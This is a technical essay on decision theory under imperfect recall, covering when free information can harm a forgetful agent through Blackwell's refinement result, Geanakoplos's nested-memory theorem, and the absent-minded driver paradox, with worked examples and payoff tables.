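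A different bet can reverse the result. If the agent has to name B, looking at an independent B raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. Suppose it has to name both bits, receiving 1 for A and x for B, and let q be the probability that the bits match, where q is at least one half. Without looking it expects 1 + qx, and after looking it expects q + x. Looking therefore changes its payoff by

(q + x) − (1 + qx) = (1 − q)(x − 1).

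So the agent should look if B is worth more to it than A. The correlation between the bits affects how much the choice matters, but not which option is better. The exception is when the bits always match, because then looking makes no difference.

The figure of 0.5 for the independent bits is an average over the two values of A. After looking, the agent has no reason to prefer either guess, so it might always guess 1. Looking would then leave its payoff unchanged if A is 1 and reduce it to zero if A is 0. The agent could also make a habit of looking only when A is 1, so that it could later infer A from remembering that it looked. To rule this out, a test should compare always looking with never looking, and average over all the states.

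The test should also require the agent to take the same action in every state where it has the same possibility set. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's textbook chapter *Modeling Knowledge* illustrates why with an example that has three equally likely states. Action x yields 3 in the first state, y yields 3 in the second and z yields 3 in the third, and each yields nothing elsewhere. Action n yields −3 in the first state and 2 in the other two. An agent with no information expects 1 from each of x, y and z, and 1/3 from n. If it happens to break the tie by taking x in the first state, y in the second and z in the third, it receives 3 every time. Suppose the agent instead learns whether the state is the first one. If it is, the agent still takes x. If it isn't, the agent expects 1.5 from y or z and a certain 2 from n, so it takes n. Its average payoff falls from 3 to 7/3. But the agent averaged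 3 only because its tie-breaking matched the true state, which an agent without information could not do.

### The refinement test

People often know what an agent will remember before they know what decisions it will face. Berker and colleagues give the example of a privacy constraint, which may be in place before anyone has settled the objective. A test that covers every decision at once is therefore useful.

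Let P0 and P1 be the agent's possibility sets before and after looking, and suppose that both are partitions. Then looking never lowers the agent's expected payoff, whatever its probabilities, actions and payoffs, if and only if P1 refines P0. This result comes from the statistician David Blackwell, and Weatherson (2026) states both directions of it in *Deference and Infinite Frames*.

To prove the first half, suppose P1 refines P0. Every old plan is still available, as in a decision tree with a single agent, so the best plan after looking is at least as good as the best plan before.

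We also have to check that an agent that waits for the information and then chooses will act as the best plan prescribes. A plan's expected payoff is a sum with one term for each possibility set E:

Σ p(E) × EU(action taken in E | E)

Because the sets don't overlap, each term depends on only one of the plan's actions, so choosing the best action in each set separately maximises the sum. *Modeling Knowledge* uses this identity to show that, with partitional information, it makes no difference whether the agent decides before or after the information arrives.

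For the other half, suppose P1 does not refine P0. Then there are two states, v and w, that the agent can tell apart before looking but not afterwards. The agent is offered a bet that pays 1 for saying "v" in state v, 1 for saying "w" in state w, and nothing in any other state. Before looking, it can give the right answer in both v and w, so its expected payoff is p(v) + p(w). After looking, it has to give the same answer in both, so at best it wins only in the more probable one. Looking therefore lowers its best expected payoff by the smaller of p(v) and p(w), which is positive as long as both states have positive probability.

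In the two-bit example, v could be the state where A and B are both 0, and w the state where A is 1 and B is 0. If B matches A nine times in ten, v has probability 0.45 and w has probability 0.05, so the agent loses 0.05 on this bet. It loses another 0.05 on the corresponding bet for the states where B is 1, so the two bets together account for the loss of 0.1.

For an agent whose earlier information was partitional, refinement is equivalent to memory of facts, and therefore to historical negative introspection. If the agent fails the test, looking would hurt it on some bet, but it may never face that bet. So we have to calculate the value of the information for the decisions it will actually make, as we did for the bets on A and B.

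### Reading a memory at face value

So far the agent has drawn every correct conclusion from what it remembers, including conclusions from having no memory of something. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021) studies agents that miss some of these conclusions. The paper, written in 1989, opens with the story in which Sherlock Holmes learns something from a dog that did nothing in the night. Geanakoplos thinks most people are more like Dr Watson. They take signals at face value, often fail to notice when nothing happens, and forget things.

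His agent starts with probabilities p(w). In state w, it conditions p on its possibility set P1(w) and takes the action that then looks best. It never considers why it has this possibility set and not another. One example is the agent that remembers a penny landing heads but forgets it landing tails, and draws no conclusion from having no memory.

Geanakoplos states three conditions on the possibility sets of such an agent.

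| Condition | On the possibility sets | For an agent remembering reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nondelusion | P1(w) contains w | It never remembers a report wrongly |
| Knowing that you know | If P1(w) contains v, then P1(v) lies inside P1(w) | If it remembers some reports, it would also remember them in any other state where they were the same |
| Nested | Any two possibility sets are disjoint, or one contains the other | It remembers reports in a fixed order |

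Every partition satisfies all three conditions, but so do some information structures with overlapping sets. For example, the forgetful penny-watcher's sets are {heads} and {heads, tails}, and the first lies inside the second.

To illustrate the conditions, Geanakoplos describes an agent that receives two reports, each good (G) or bad (B). Suppose it remembers every good report and forgets every bad one. Its possibility sets are

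P1(GG) = {GG}, P1(GB) = {GG, GB}, P1(BG) = {GG, BG}, P1(BB) = all four states.

This information structure satisfies nondelusion and knowing that you know, but its sets are not nested. The sets for GB and BG share the state GG, and neither contains the other. The agent remembers only the first report after GB and only the second after BG, so there is no fixed order in which it remembers the reports.

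Another agent remembers both reports when they are the same, because the pattern is simple. After GB it remembers only that the first was good, and after BG it remembers nothing, so it never remembers the second report without the first. The sets of states consistent with its memories are {GG}, {BB}, {GG, GB} and the set of all four states. These sets are nested.

Remembering facts in a fixed order produces nested possibility sets. Say an agent has a list of facts and in each state remembers them from the top down to some point. In one state it remembers the first two facts, and in another the first five. If the first two facts are the same in both states, every state compatible with the longer memory is also compatible with the shorter one, so one possibility set contains the other. If either fact differs, no state is compatible with both memories, so the sets are disjoint. Geanakoplos also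 proves the converse, that after a suitable relabelling of the states, any nested possibility sets that satisfy nondelusion describe an agent with an ordered memory. The order might be from most to least important, or from most to least recent. An agent that always loses its oldest memories first therefore meets this condition, while one that loses bad news may not.

### Geanakoplos's theorem

The theorem applies when there are finitely many states, P0 is a partition, and P1(w) lies inside P0(w) for every w. If P1 satisfies all three conditions, a face-value agent does at least as well on average with P1 as with P0, whatever its probabilities, actions and payoffs. Conversely, if P1 fails any of the conditions, there is some coarser partition P0 and some decision for which the agent does strictly worse with P1.

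The coarsest P0 puts all the states in one set and represents an agent that knows nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees that a face-value agent satisfying the conditions will do no worse than an ignorant one. It does not rule out losses from displacement, because it assumes that P1(w) lies inside P0(w). The agent that saw the penny land tails and forgot has gone from {tails} to {heads, tails}. It may do worse than its earlier self, and the theorem guarantees only that it will do no worse than an agent that never saw the penny.

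Geanakoplos proves the first direction by induction on the number of states. With one state there is nothing to prove. For a larger number, assume that the theorem holds for every smaller number, and divide the states into three groups. Let S contain the states in which the agent learns nothing, because its possibility set contains every state. Let X be the largest possibility set that leaves out at least one state, and let Y contain the states that are in neither S nor X. (If every state is in S, the agent has learned nothing and the theorem is trivial.)

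If the true state is in X, then the agent's possibility set lies inside X, because it knows what it knows. If the true state is in Y, the possibility set lies inside Y, for the following reasons:

1. By nondelusion, it contains the true state, so it does not lie inside X.
2. It does not contain X, because it would then be larger than X, and X is the largest set that leaves anything out.
3. Since the sets are nested, it must therefore be disjoint from X.
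4. It contains no state from S. If it did, knowing that you know would require it to contain every state, and the true state would belong to S.

The agent faces separate, smaller problems in X and in Y. Splitting the coarser partition P0 along the boundaries of the three groups cannot lower the agent's payoff in X and Y, by the refinement test. By the induction assumption, the agent does at least as well there with P1 as with this split partition. In S it has learned nothing. If S contains any states, the agent must have learned nothing from P0 either, so it acts in S as it would have acted before. Adding up the payoffs from the three groups gives the theorem.

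### Three bets

Geanakoplos illustrates the theorem with three examples. In each, the agent can accept or decline a bet, and declining pays nothing. The table shows the bet's actual payoff in each state and the payoff the agent expects given its possibility set.

| Example | State | Probability | Possibility set | Bet pays | Agent expects | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | a | 2/7 | {a, b} | −1 | 1/5 | Accept |
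| | b | 3/7 | {b} | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| | c | 2/7 | {b, c} | −1 | 1/5 | Accept |
| 2.2 | a | 1/3 | {a, b, c} | −2 | −1/3 | Decline |
| | b | 1/3 | {b, c} | −2 | 1/2 | Accept |
| | c | 1/3 | {a, b, c} | 3 | −1/3 | Decline |
| 2.3 | a | 1/2 | {a} | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| | b | 1/2 | {a, b} | −2 | −1/2 | Decline |

Example 2.1 fails only the nested condition. It has the same structure as the agent that remembers only good reports, without the state where both are bad. States a, b and c correspond to GB, GG and BG, and the agent is betting that both reports were good. If just one was good, it remembers that one and gives GG a probability of (3/7)/(5/7) = 3/5, which is enough for it to bet. It also bets when both were good, so its average payoff is −2/7 + 3/7 − 2/7 = −1/7. An ignorant agent would decline the bet because it loses 1/7 on average. The information therefore leaves the face-value agent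 worse off by 1/7 on average.

*Modeling Knowledge* presents the same structure as a sales trick. A seller offers a buyer a bet that pays $3 in the second of three equally likely states and loses $2 in the other two. To make the bet more attractive, he promises true "bonus" information. In the first state he will tell her that the third has not occurred, and in the third state he will tell her that the first has not. In the second state she knows it is the second. If she takes what he tells her at face value, she accepts every time and loses a third of a dollar on average. If she decides in advance to accept only when sure of the second state, she gains a dollar on average with the same information. She also avoids this loss if she considers why the seller chose to tell her what he did.

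In Example 2.2 the sets are nested, but the agent does not always know what it knows. This could happen if the agent found out whether the state was a, but remembers the answer only if the state is b. In b it remembers that the state is not a, but it still considers c possible, even though it would have forgotten the answer in c. It accepts the bet only in b, where it loses 2, so its average payoff is −2/3. An agent with no information declines and gets 0. In a two-player variation, Geanakoplos has the agent bet against an opponent with no information. The opponent is always willing to bet, because the agent accepts only in b, where the opponent wins. The agent therefore loses to an opponent that never knows more than it does.

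Example 2.3 has the structure of the penny-watcher's memory and satisfies all three conditions. The agent accepts the bet when it would win, declines when it would lose, and gains 1/2 on average. Here, failing to learn from silence doesn't reduce the agent's average gain. With other payoffs it could, though never below what an ignorant agent would get. Suppose the bet pays 2 in a and −1 in b. The ignorant agent and the face-value agent both accept in both states and average 1/2, while an agent that recognised b would decline there and average 1.

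To prove the converse of the theorem, Geanakoplos embeds these examples in larger problems by giving probability zero to all but three states. If the first two conditions hold and the sets are not nested, we can always find three states with the pattern of Example 2.1. If knowing that you know fails, we need to change the bet in Example 2.2 so that it loses 4 instead of 2 in state a. The agent then loses 2/3 on average in every such case, as long as nondelusion holds.

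Two equally likely states, a and b, are enough to show how free information can hurt an agent when nondelusion fails. Suppose the information always leads the agent to believe that the state is b, even when it is a, and the agent can take a bet that pays 1 in b and loses 2 in a. It accepts every time and loses 1/2 on average, although an agent without the information would decline.

### Independent gaps in memory

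Free information can be safe for an agent with one gap in its memory but unsafe for an agent with two similar gaps. In *Externalism and the Value of Information*, Das gives a pair of cases about perception that carry over to memory. In the first, you are about to look at a wall that has a 0.99 chance of being red and a 0.01 chance of being white under red light. If it is red, you will know that it is. If it is white, you will learn nothing and keep your present probabilities. You can accept a bet that pays $100 if the wall is red and loses $10,000 if it is not. Without looking, you would expect to lose $1 by accepting, so you would decline. After looking, you accept if the wall is red and decline if it is white, so you gain $99 on average.

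In the second case, the wall is also sandalwood with probability 0.99, independently of its colour. If it is sandalwood, you will know this from the smell. If it is ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it, you will learn nothing about the wood. The bet pays $100 if the wall is both red and sandalwood, and loses $5,000 otherwise. Before you look, the bet has an expected loss of $1.49, so you decline it. If you look and the wall is red but ordinary wood, you will know it is red and still give sandalwood a probability of 0.99. The bet then seems worth $49, so you accept it and lose $5,000. The same happens if the wall is white sandalwood. If you look, you lose on average 0.0198 × 5,000 − 0.9801 × 100, or about $0.99.

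Das's second wall has the same possibility sets as the agent that remembers good reports and forgets bad ones. Suppose a person records only successful tests, keeping a separate notebook for each of two machines. Either notebook alone would give her nested possibility sets. If she takes both at face value, she may trust the pair too much when only one machine has passed. Das argues that nesting should fail whenever an agent relies on several fallible sources that err independently.

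According to Weatherson, some philosophers have argued that evidence must be nested because gathering free evidence is always worthwhile. Das and others reject this argument. Whoever is right about evidence, it would be strange to argue that a person cannot have two such notebooks just because she would do better without them.

Weatherson also shows that the theorem depends on the earlier information being a partition. In his example, a bet pays 3, 9 or −6 in three equally likely states. An agent with no information accepts the bet and averages 2.

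| State | Bet pays | Less information | Choice | More information | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | {1, 2, 3} | Accept | {1, 3} | Decline |
| 2 | 9 | {2, 3} | Accept | {2} | Accept |
| 3 | −6 | {3} | Decline | {3} | Decline |

Both columns of possibility sets satisfy Geanakoplos's three conditions, and each set on the right lies inside the corresponding set on the left. Yet the agent averages 4 with less information and only 3 with more. In state 1, the agent with more information has ruled out state 2, where the bet pays most, so it declines a bet it would have won. A forgetful agent that already takes an old memory at face value can therefore end up worse off by looking at something new, even if it forgets nothing further and its later possibility sets satisfy all three conditions.

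The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many states and actions. In Weatherson's example, the true state is a number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the agent picks a threshold t. It receives t if the number is above the threshold and loses 1 otherwise. An agent with no information does best with a threshold of 0 and always receives 0. Now suppose that when the number is x, the agent learns only that the number is at least x. It is then practically certain that the number is greater than x, so it picks x as its threshold and expects to receive x. But the number is exactly x, so the agent always loses 1. The example relies on payoffs that jump at the threshold, and Weatherson leaves open whether continuous payoffs would restore the theorem.

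### Being harmed by information and refusing it

The agent in Example 2.1 loses 1/7 on average by looking, but it does not notice because it expects to win whenever it bets. We can see the loss because we know what it remembers in each state and can average over the states using its own prior. Geanakoplos shows that a face-value agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian with a mistaken prior about its signals. In Example 2.3, the agent always has a memory in a and never has one in b, but it reasons as if having no memory were equally likely in both states.

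Whether an agent refuses information depends on what it expects of its memory. In Example 2.1, an agent that expects to read its memory correctly will think it can learn the true state and bet only in b. It will value the information at 3/7, accept it, and lose 1/7. If it foresees that it will take its memory at face value, it will refuse. The same is true of displacement. An agent that knows it has room for one bit will refuse to look at B if it has to name A, but one that overestimates its capacity will look and then find that it cannot name A with confidence. An agent that underestimates its memory may refuse information that would have helped it.

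There is an obvious reply to this account of refusal. If the agent knows its own memory rule well enough to foresee the loss, why doesn't it use the rule to avoid it? An agent that knows its rule can ask in which states it would have exactly the possibility set it has now, and rule out all the others. Geanakoplos makes the same point, noting that an agent aware of its errors would replace P1(w) with

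{v : P1(v) = P1(w)}.

These sets always form a partition. In Example 2.1 the agent has a different possibility set in each state, so it could always work out the true state. In Example 2.2 it could tell b from the other two states, but could not tell a from c. It would then decline the bet in b and accept it in a and c, where it pays 1/2 on average. The next table gives the average payoff in each case.

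| Case | No information | Memory read at face value | Memory read with knowledge of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2.1 | 0 | −1/7 | 3/7 |
| Example 2.2 | 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Example 2.3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Seller's bonus information | $0 | −$1/3 | $1 |
| Red sandalwood wall | $0 | −$0.99 | $98.01 |

A result by Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, supports the reply. Suppose an agent knows its own probabilities and is certain of everything it knows, and its present probability for each event equals the average of its later ones. Fukuda proves that the agent's possibility sets must form a partition, except perhaps on states with a total probability of zero. If every state has positive probability, an agent whose sets overlap without being equal must violate at least one of these conditions.

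In Example 2.1, the agent's current probability for state b differs from the average of its later probabilities. It now gives b a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. Later it will give b a probability of 1 if the state is b and 3/5 otherwise, for an average of about 0.77. An agent that can predict such a change knows that it will misread its memory, but it can't conclude from this alone that it will be worse off. In Example 2.3, the agent's probability for state a rises from 0.5 to an average of 0.75, and the agent still gains by looking.

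The reply shows that refusal makes sense only if the agent understands its memory rule when the offer comes and fails to apply it later. The agent may forget the rule. The contestant with the card knew the host's rule while watching him, and would have had good reason then to worry about forgetting it. An agent may also remember the rule but have no time to work out its consequences. Geanakoplos observes that it is easy to add up the price of a basket of goods, but takes much longer to deduce from the prices what the weather was like around the world. Or the agent may be unsure how it will reason when the time comes. Sometimes someone else decides what the agent will see, and knows its memory rule even if the agent never does.

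An agent that does not know its memory rule may still learn about the state from its own choices. In Example 2.2 it accepts the bet only in b. If it knows its plan and notices that it is about to accept, it can infer that the state is b and change its mind. In Example 2.1 it accepts in every state, so it learns nothing from noticing its choice and still loses.

### A checklist

To judge whether free information can hurt a particular agent, write down its possibility set in every state before and after looking, and then work through these questions:

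1. **Is anything displaced?** Look for a state that the agent had ruled out before looking and considers possible afterwards. If there is one, calculate the average payoff with and without the information for the decision the agent will face, since looking may help with one bet and hurt with another.
2. **Does the agent read silence correctly?** If it asks what it would have remembered in each state, its later information is a partition. Provided that its earlier information was one too and nothing is displaced, no bet can make looking harmful.
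3. **If it takes its memory at face value, is the memory ordered?** It should remember things in a fixed order, never remember them wrongly, and remember the same things whenever they turned out the same way. With finitely many states, a partition to begin with and nothing displaced, such an agent is also safe. Otherwise, calculate the payoff for the actual decision.
4. **If looking would cost the agent something, does it foresee the loss when the offer comes?** An agent that does not foresee it will accept the information, and only someone else who knows how its memory works can keep the information from it.

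## Checking whether the agent will carry out its plan

A lone agent that can fix its whole plan in advance never does worse when free information splits its information sets, because it can still follow any of its old plans. A lone agent therefore has only two reasons to refuse free information. The information may displace an older memory, or the agent may later depart from the best plan, as the buyer did when she took the seller's bonus information at face value.

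An agent with perfect recall and unchanging goals has no reason to depart from its best plan. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call a strategy time consistent if, at every information set it reaches, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. Under perfect recall, the time-consistent strategies are exactly the optimal ones, but they showed that this can fail when recall is imperfect.

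### The absent-minded driver

In their best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which gives him a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The two exits therefore form a single information set, so his plan has to be the same for both.

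Suppose first that he cannot randomise. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that on this plan he will pass both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now would give him 0 or 4, an average of 2, which is better than 1. But if this argument persuades him now, it would also have persuaded him at the first exit, and he would have left the highway there. So he must be at the first exit and should continue, which returns him to his original plan and restarts the argument.

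Now let him randomise, continuing with probability *p* at each exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. Randomising helps only because he is absentminded. Isbell had shown that without absentmindedness some plan with no randomness does at least as well as any other, because the payoff is then a straight-line function of the probabilities at each information set. Here the payoff is a curved function of *p* because the same *p* applies twice on one path.

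At an exit, the driver reviews this plan. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first exit. If he follows the plan on many trips, he reaches the first exit every time and the second two times in three, so α = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He considers a new probability *p* for this exit and any later one. From the first exit this is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², and from the second it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), so overall he expects

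α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*).

The best choice is *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 when α is 3/5. He expects 1.8 from switching to 1/3 and 1.6 from keeping to the plan. His preferences have not changed, and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. But a driver who switches at every exit averages only V(1/3) = 1 per trip, so in the bar he would give up a payoff of as much as 1/3 to make sure he keeps to the plan.

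He may then notice that he would have made the same change at an earlier exit. If he continues with probability 1/3, the probability that he is at the first exit is 3/4, and the formula now gives 1/2. Repeating the argument leads him to continue with probability 4/9, which is the only time-consistent strategy. Its average payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is lower than the optimal strategy's.

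### Visits and trips

The driver also values his plan more at an exit (1.6) than he did at the bar (4/3). In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) use the example of a passenger who makes no driving decisions to explain such changes. His car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that he cannot tell apart. At the start, he gives probability 1/4 to passing both. At an intersection, he is at the first with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3, so the chance of passing both is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

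Suppose someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. Buying one at the start would lose him $5 on average, but buying one at an intersection seems to gain him $3.33 on average. Buying at every intersection he reaches is a good policy and gains him an average of $5 per trip, because he buys two tickets on trips where the car gets past the first intersection, and only those trips can win.

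The passenger's probability of 1/3 is right for a bet that is repeated at each visit to an intersection, but the driver receives only one payoff per trip. If he averages over visits, he gives extra weight to the trips on which he gets past the first exit, the ones with positive payoffs. This is why he values his plan at 1.6 although it earns 4/3.

### Taking the other exit as given

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote the two premises of that argument, which are that the driver can determine his action only at the exit where he is, and that he knows whatever reasoning holds at one exit must also hold at the other.

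Let *q* be the probability that he continues at the other exit, which he takes as given, and let *p* be the probability he chooses here. Then α = 1/(1 + *q*). If he is at the first exit, he expects *p*(4 − 3*q*), and if he is at the second, he expects 4 − 3*p*. Together these give

[4*q* + *p*(4 − 6*q*)] / (1 + *q*).

He does best to continue for certain if *q* is below 2/3 and to exit for certain if it is above 2/3. He is willing to randomise as he expects to at the other exit only if *q* = 2/3, because exiting and continuing are then each worth 1.6. The plan made in the bar therefore passes the test, which Aumann and colleagues call action-optimality.

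The expression 4 − 6*q* is the slope of the planning payoff V at *q*. This slope is zero at the best randomised plan, so a small change at one exit, with the other held fixed, brings no gain. A randomised plan that is optimal in advance therefore also passes the test at the exit. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the general result under the name "modified multiself consistency" and credit discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson.

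Piccione and Rubinstein do not accept that the only reasonable view for a driver who changes his mind at an exit is to treat the change as a single event, with no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances later. Aumann and colleagues can answer that the change may well be evidence about his other choice, but that having this evidence does not let him control that choice.

A different objection to the calculation that led from 2/3 to 1/3 is that it applies the new *p* to this exit and any later one, while α = 3/5 assumes that the driver followed the old plan at any earlier one. But if he is at the second exit, he has already been through the same deliberation at the first. The driver who settles on 4/9 has corrected his estimate of α, but each time he chooses *p*, he still treats his choice at the earlier exit as fixed and his choice at the later one as open.

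Piccione and Rubinstein describe a version in which the driver does have this power. At each exit, a computer draws "exit" or "continue" according to the original plan. The driver can type Y to accept the draw, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other probability from this exit on, without prompting him again. Suppose that probability is 1/3. If he believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, his expected payoff is 1.8 from typing N and 1.6 from typing Y. So he should type N, even though the original plan was optimal.

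But the N key gives him something he lacked in the bar, an instruction that stays in force from the first exit to the second. A planner who knew about the key would use it. If the driver types N with probability *r* whenever the computer asks him, his average payoff is

*r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 2/3 × (2 + *r*).

His expected payoff is 4/3 if he never types N and 1 if he always does, but it reaches 1.375 if he types N one time in four. At that rate, both keys have the same expected payoff at the prompt, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The conflict appeared because the planner had left out an option that the driver had at the exit. Aumann and colleagues are right about the original story, in which nothing he decides at one exit carries over to the next. But we can't tell from the information set alone whether decisions carry over, and Piccione and Rubinstein are right that a model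 of a forgetful agent has to specify how its present self can affect its later self.

The reply is weaker when the driver has no way to randomise. If he expects to continue at the other exit, he should exit here. If he expects to exit there, he must be at the first exit now and should continue. So no choice is action-optimal, though the best plan is still to continue. Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, lists this among the drawbacks of action-optimality and asks why the driver shouldn't remember or recompute the plan at each exit and carry it out. Piccione and Rubinstein also think the right rule is to commit to the best advance plan, but they are puzzled that reasoning at the exit seems to lead to a different choice.

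### Matching beliefs to choices

Other replies change what the driver believes or what he controls. Halpern proposed that an agent reconsiders only the first time it reaches an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein object that if the driver can infer from wanting to change plans that he is at the first exit, he should also draw inferences when he doesn't want to change them. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the problem should be modeled so that no path crosses the same information set twice. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may come first. In their only symmetric equilibrium, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2, which no plan of the original driver can achieve.

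The driver also needs a way to assign probabilities to being at each exit. Counting visits gives 3/5 for the first exit under the plan, while counting trips and dividing each trip's probability equally among its visits gives 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find both rules reasonable, but they note that counting trips can expose an agent to repeated losing bets if the agent judges each bet separately.

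The same choice arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and she cannot remember an earlier waking. Conitzer reports in *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall* that the right belief depends on how she makes decisions. If she follows causal decision theory and takes her other choices as given, she avoids certain losses by counting each waking separately. If she follows evidential decision theory and treats her present choice as evidence of what she does on the other waking, she avoids them by counting each run of the experiment once. The calculations for the driver follow the same pattern.

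| How the driver assigns probabilities | Takes the other exit as given | Expects the same choice at both exits |
|---|---|---|
| By visits | Continues with probability 0.67, averages 1.33 | Continues with probability 0.53, averages 1.28 |
| By trips | Continues with probability 0.74, averages 1.32 | Continues with probability 0.67, averages 1.33 |

Two of the four combinations recover the best plan. A commenter on Wei Dai's post attributes the figure of 0.53 to double counting, since a trip past both exits involves two decisions but only one payoff. Both successful combinations are open to dispute. Conitzer constructed a variant with rooms of different colours and argues that an evidential agent can be made to lose for certain in it, even if the agent counts by runs.

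Later work mostly studies the two successful combinations side by side. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) selects two equilibrium concepts for forgetful agents, both of which include the best advance plan. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), a negotiator who cannot tell one round from another reaches the same equilibria whether she commits in advance or chooses at each offer. But this agreement depends on partitional information. Board relaxes that assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and finds a case where the best plan is not action-optimal.

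### A coin the agent will forget

Even an agent that isn't absentminded may have reason to abandon its plan. Another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples can be described with a fair coin toss. The agent sees how the coin landed, then either stops or continues. If it continues, it must later call heads or tails, by which time it will have forgotten what it saw. Halpern and Pass (2016) give the payoffs in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*.

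| Coin | Stop | Go on, then call heads | Go on, then call tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Tails | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails, and call tails. It is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3. But when the coin lands heads, the agent can see that going on and calling heads would earn it 3 instead of 2, so it wants to change the plan.

An agent that doesn't look at the coin stops, because stopping gives it a certain 2, while going on gives an expected 0.5 if it calls heads or −1 if it calls tails. Looking is worth 3 − 2 = 1 more, provided that the agent keeps to its plan. If it goes on after heads as well as after tails, the result depends on its later call. A later self that follows the original plan calls tails, and the average is (−6 + 4)/2 = −1. If it realises that it would have gone on either way, it calls heads, and the average is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5.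 Both averages are below 2, so an agent that foresees either outcome should refuse to look.

An agent that understood its own memory would not make this change. Battigalli (1997) asks how the agent can plan to change a later action if it will be unable to tell, when it acts, that the plan has changed. If the agent will forget the instruction to call heads, it should expect to call tails, and so it should stop, as it planned. If it will remember the instruction, it can call correctly in both cases, for an average of 3.5. But then, as Halpern pointed out, the information set no longer describes what the agent knows, because by remembering what to call it effectively remembers how the coin landed.

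Piccione and Rubinstein reply that an agent can remember an instruction after forgetting the information behind it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to signal whether to open fire. Someone may likewise forget a detailed report but remember its conclusion. So a change of plan does harm only when the agent wrongly expects its later self to know about it.

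The agent must also remember its original plan or be able to work it out again. In the coin example, it could work the plan out from the payoffs. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after tails so that a correct call always brings 3 and a wrong one −6. Two plans are now equally good, each worth 2.5. The agent can go on only after heads and call heads, or go on only after tails and call tails. If it will later forget which plan it chose, a random call brings −1.5 on average, so it does better to stop whatever it sees. Looking at the coin is then worth nothing, but does no harm.

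Piccione and Rubinstein give a condition under which the agent has no such incentive to depart from its plan. The condition is that, for any two histories that the agent cannot tell apart now and that first diverged at a chance event, the agent passed through the same information sets in both. If this holds and the agent is not absentminded, its best plans are exactly its time-consistent ones. The condition allows the agent to forget its own earlier actions. The coin example violates it because seeing heads and seeing tails put the agent in different information sets, and the agent later cannot tell which it saw.

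### The agent as a team of selves

An agent that cannot bind its later self has to predict what that self will do. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) describes the standard approach, in which the agent correctly anticipates its future actions and does the best it can now, resulting in an intrapersonal equilibrium. This approach treats the agent as a team whose members want the same thing, with each member choosing at its own information set and taking the others' choices as given.

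An agent's earlier and later selves can share a goal and still do badly. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. Going right twice gives a payoff of 2, going left twice gives 1, and a mismatch gives 0. Going right twice is an equilibrium, but so is going left twice, because neither self can gain by changing its choice alone. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses a similar example to show that the bad equilibrium remains however large the best payoff becomes.

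Free information can create a bad equilibrium where there was none. Suppose a gardener plants either tomatoes or cress in the morning. In the evening he decides whether to water the bed, having forgotten what he planted. Watered tomatoes are worth 10 to him, watered cress is worth 1, and an unwatered bed is worth nothing. Watering is better whichever he planted, so his evening self waters. His morning self expects this and plants tomatoes, so the only equilibrium gives him 10.

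Now someone offers to label the bed so that he will know in the evening what he planted. The good equilibrium remains, but there is a second one, in which his evening self waters the bed if the label says cress and leaves it dry if the label says tomatoes. His morning self expects this and plants cress, so the payoff is 1. The evening self has no better response to the label it actually sees. Its policy for tomatoes is foolish, but it never acts on that policy because he never plants any.

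| | Plan fixed in advance | Worst equilibrium of the two selves |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 10 | 10 |
| Label | 10 | 1 |

In the worst case, the label is worth 1 − 10 = −9. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* gives an example with the same structure and treats such equilibria as a defect in the solution concept, since a lone player could always ignore the extra information. The remedy is to assume that every action has a small probability of happening by mistake, and to require each self's choice to stay nearly optimal as these probabilities shrink to zero. If the gardener might plant tomatoes by accident, his evening self must respond sensibly to the tomato label, which means watering. His morning self then plants tomatoes. With perfect recall, only optimal behaviour passes this test.

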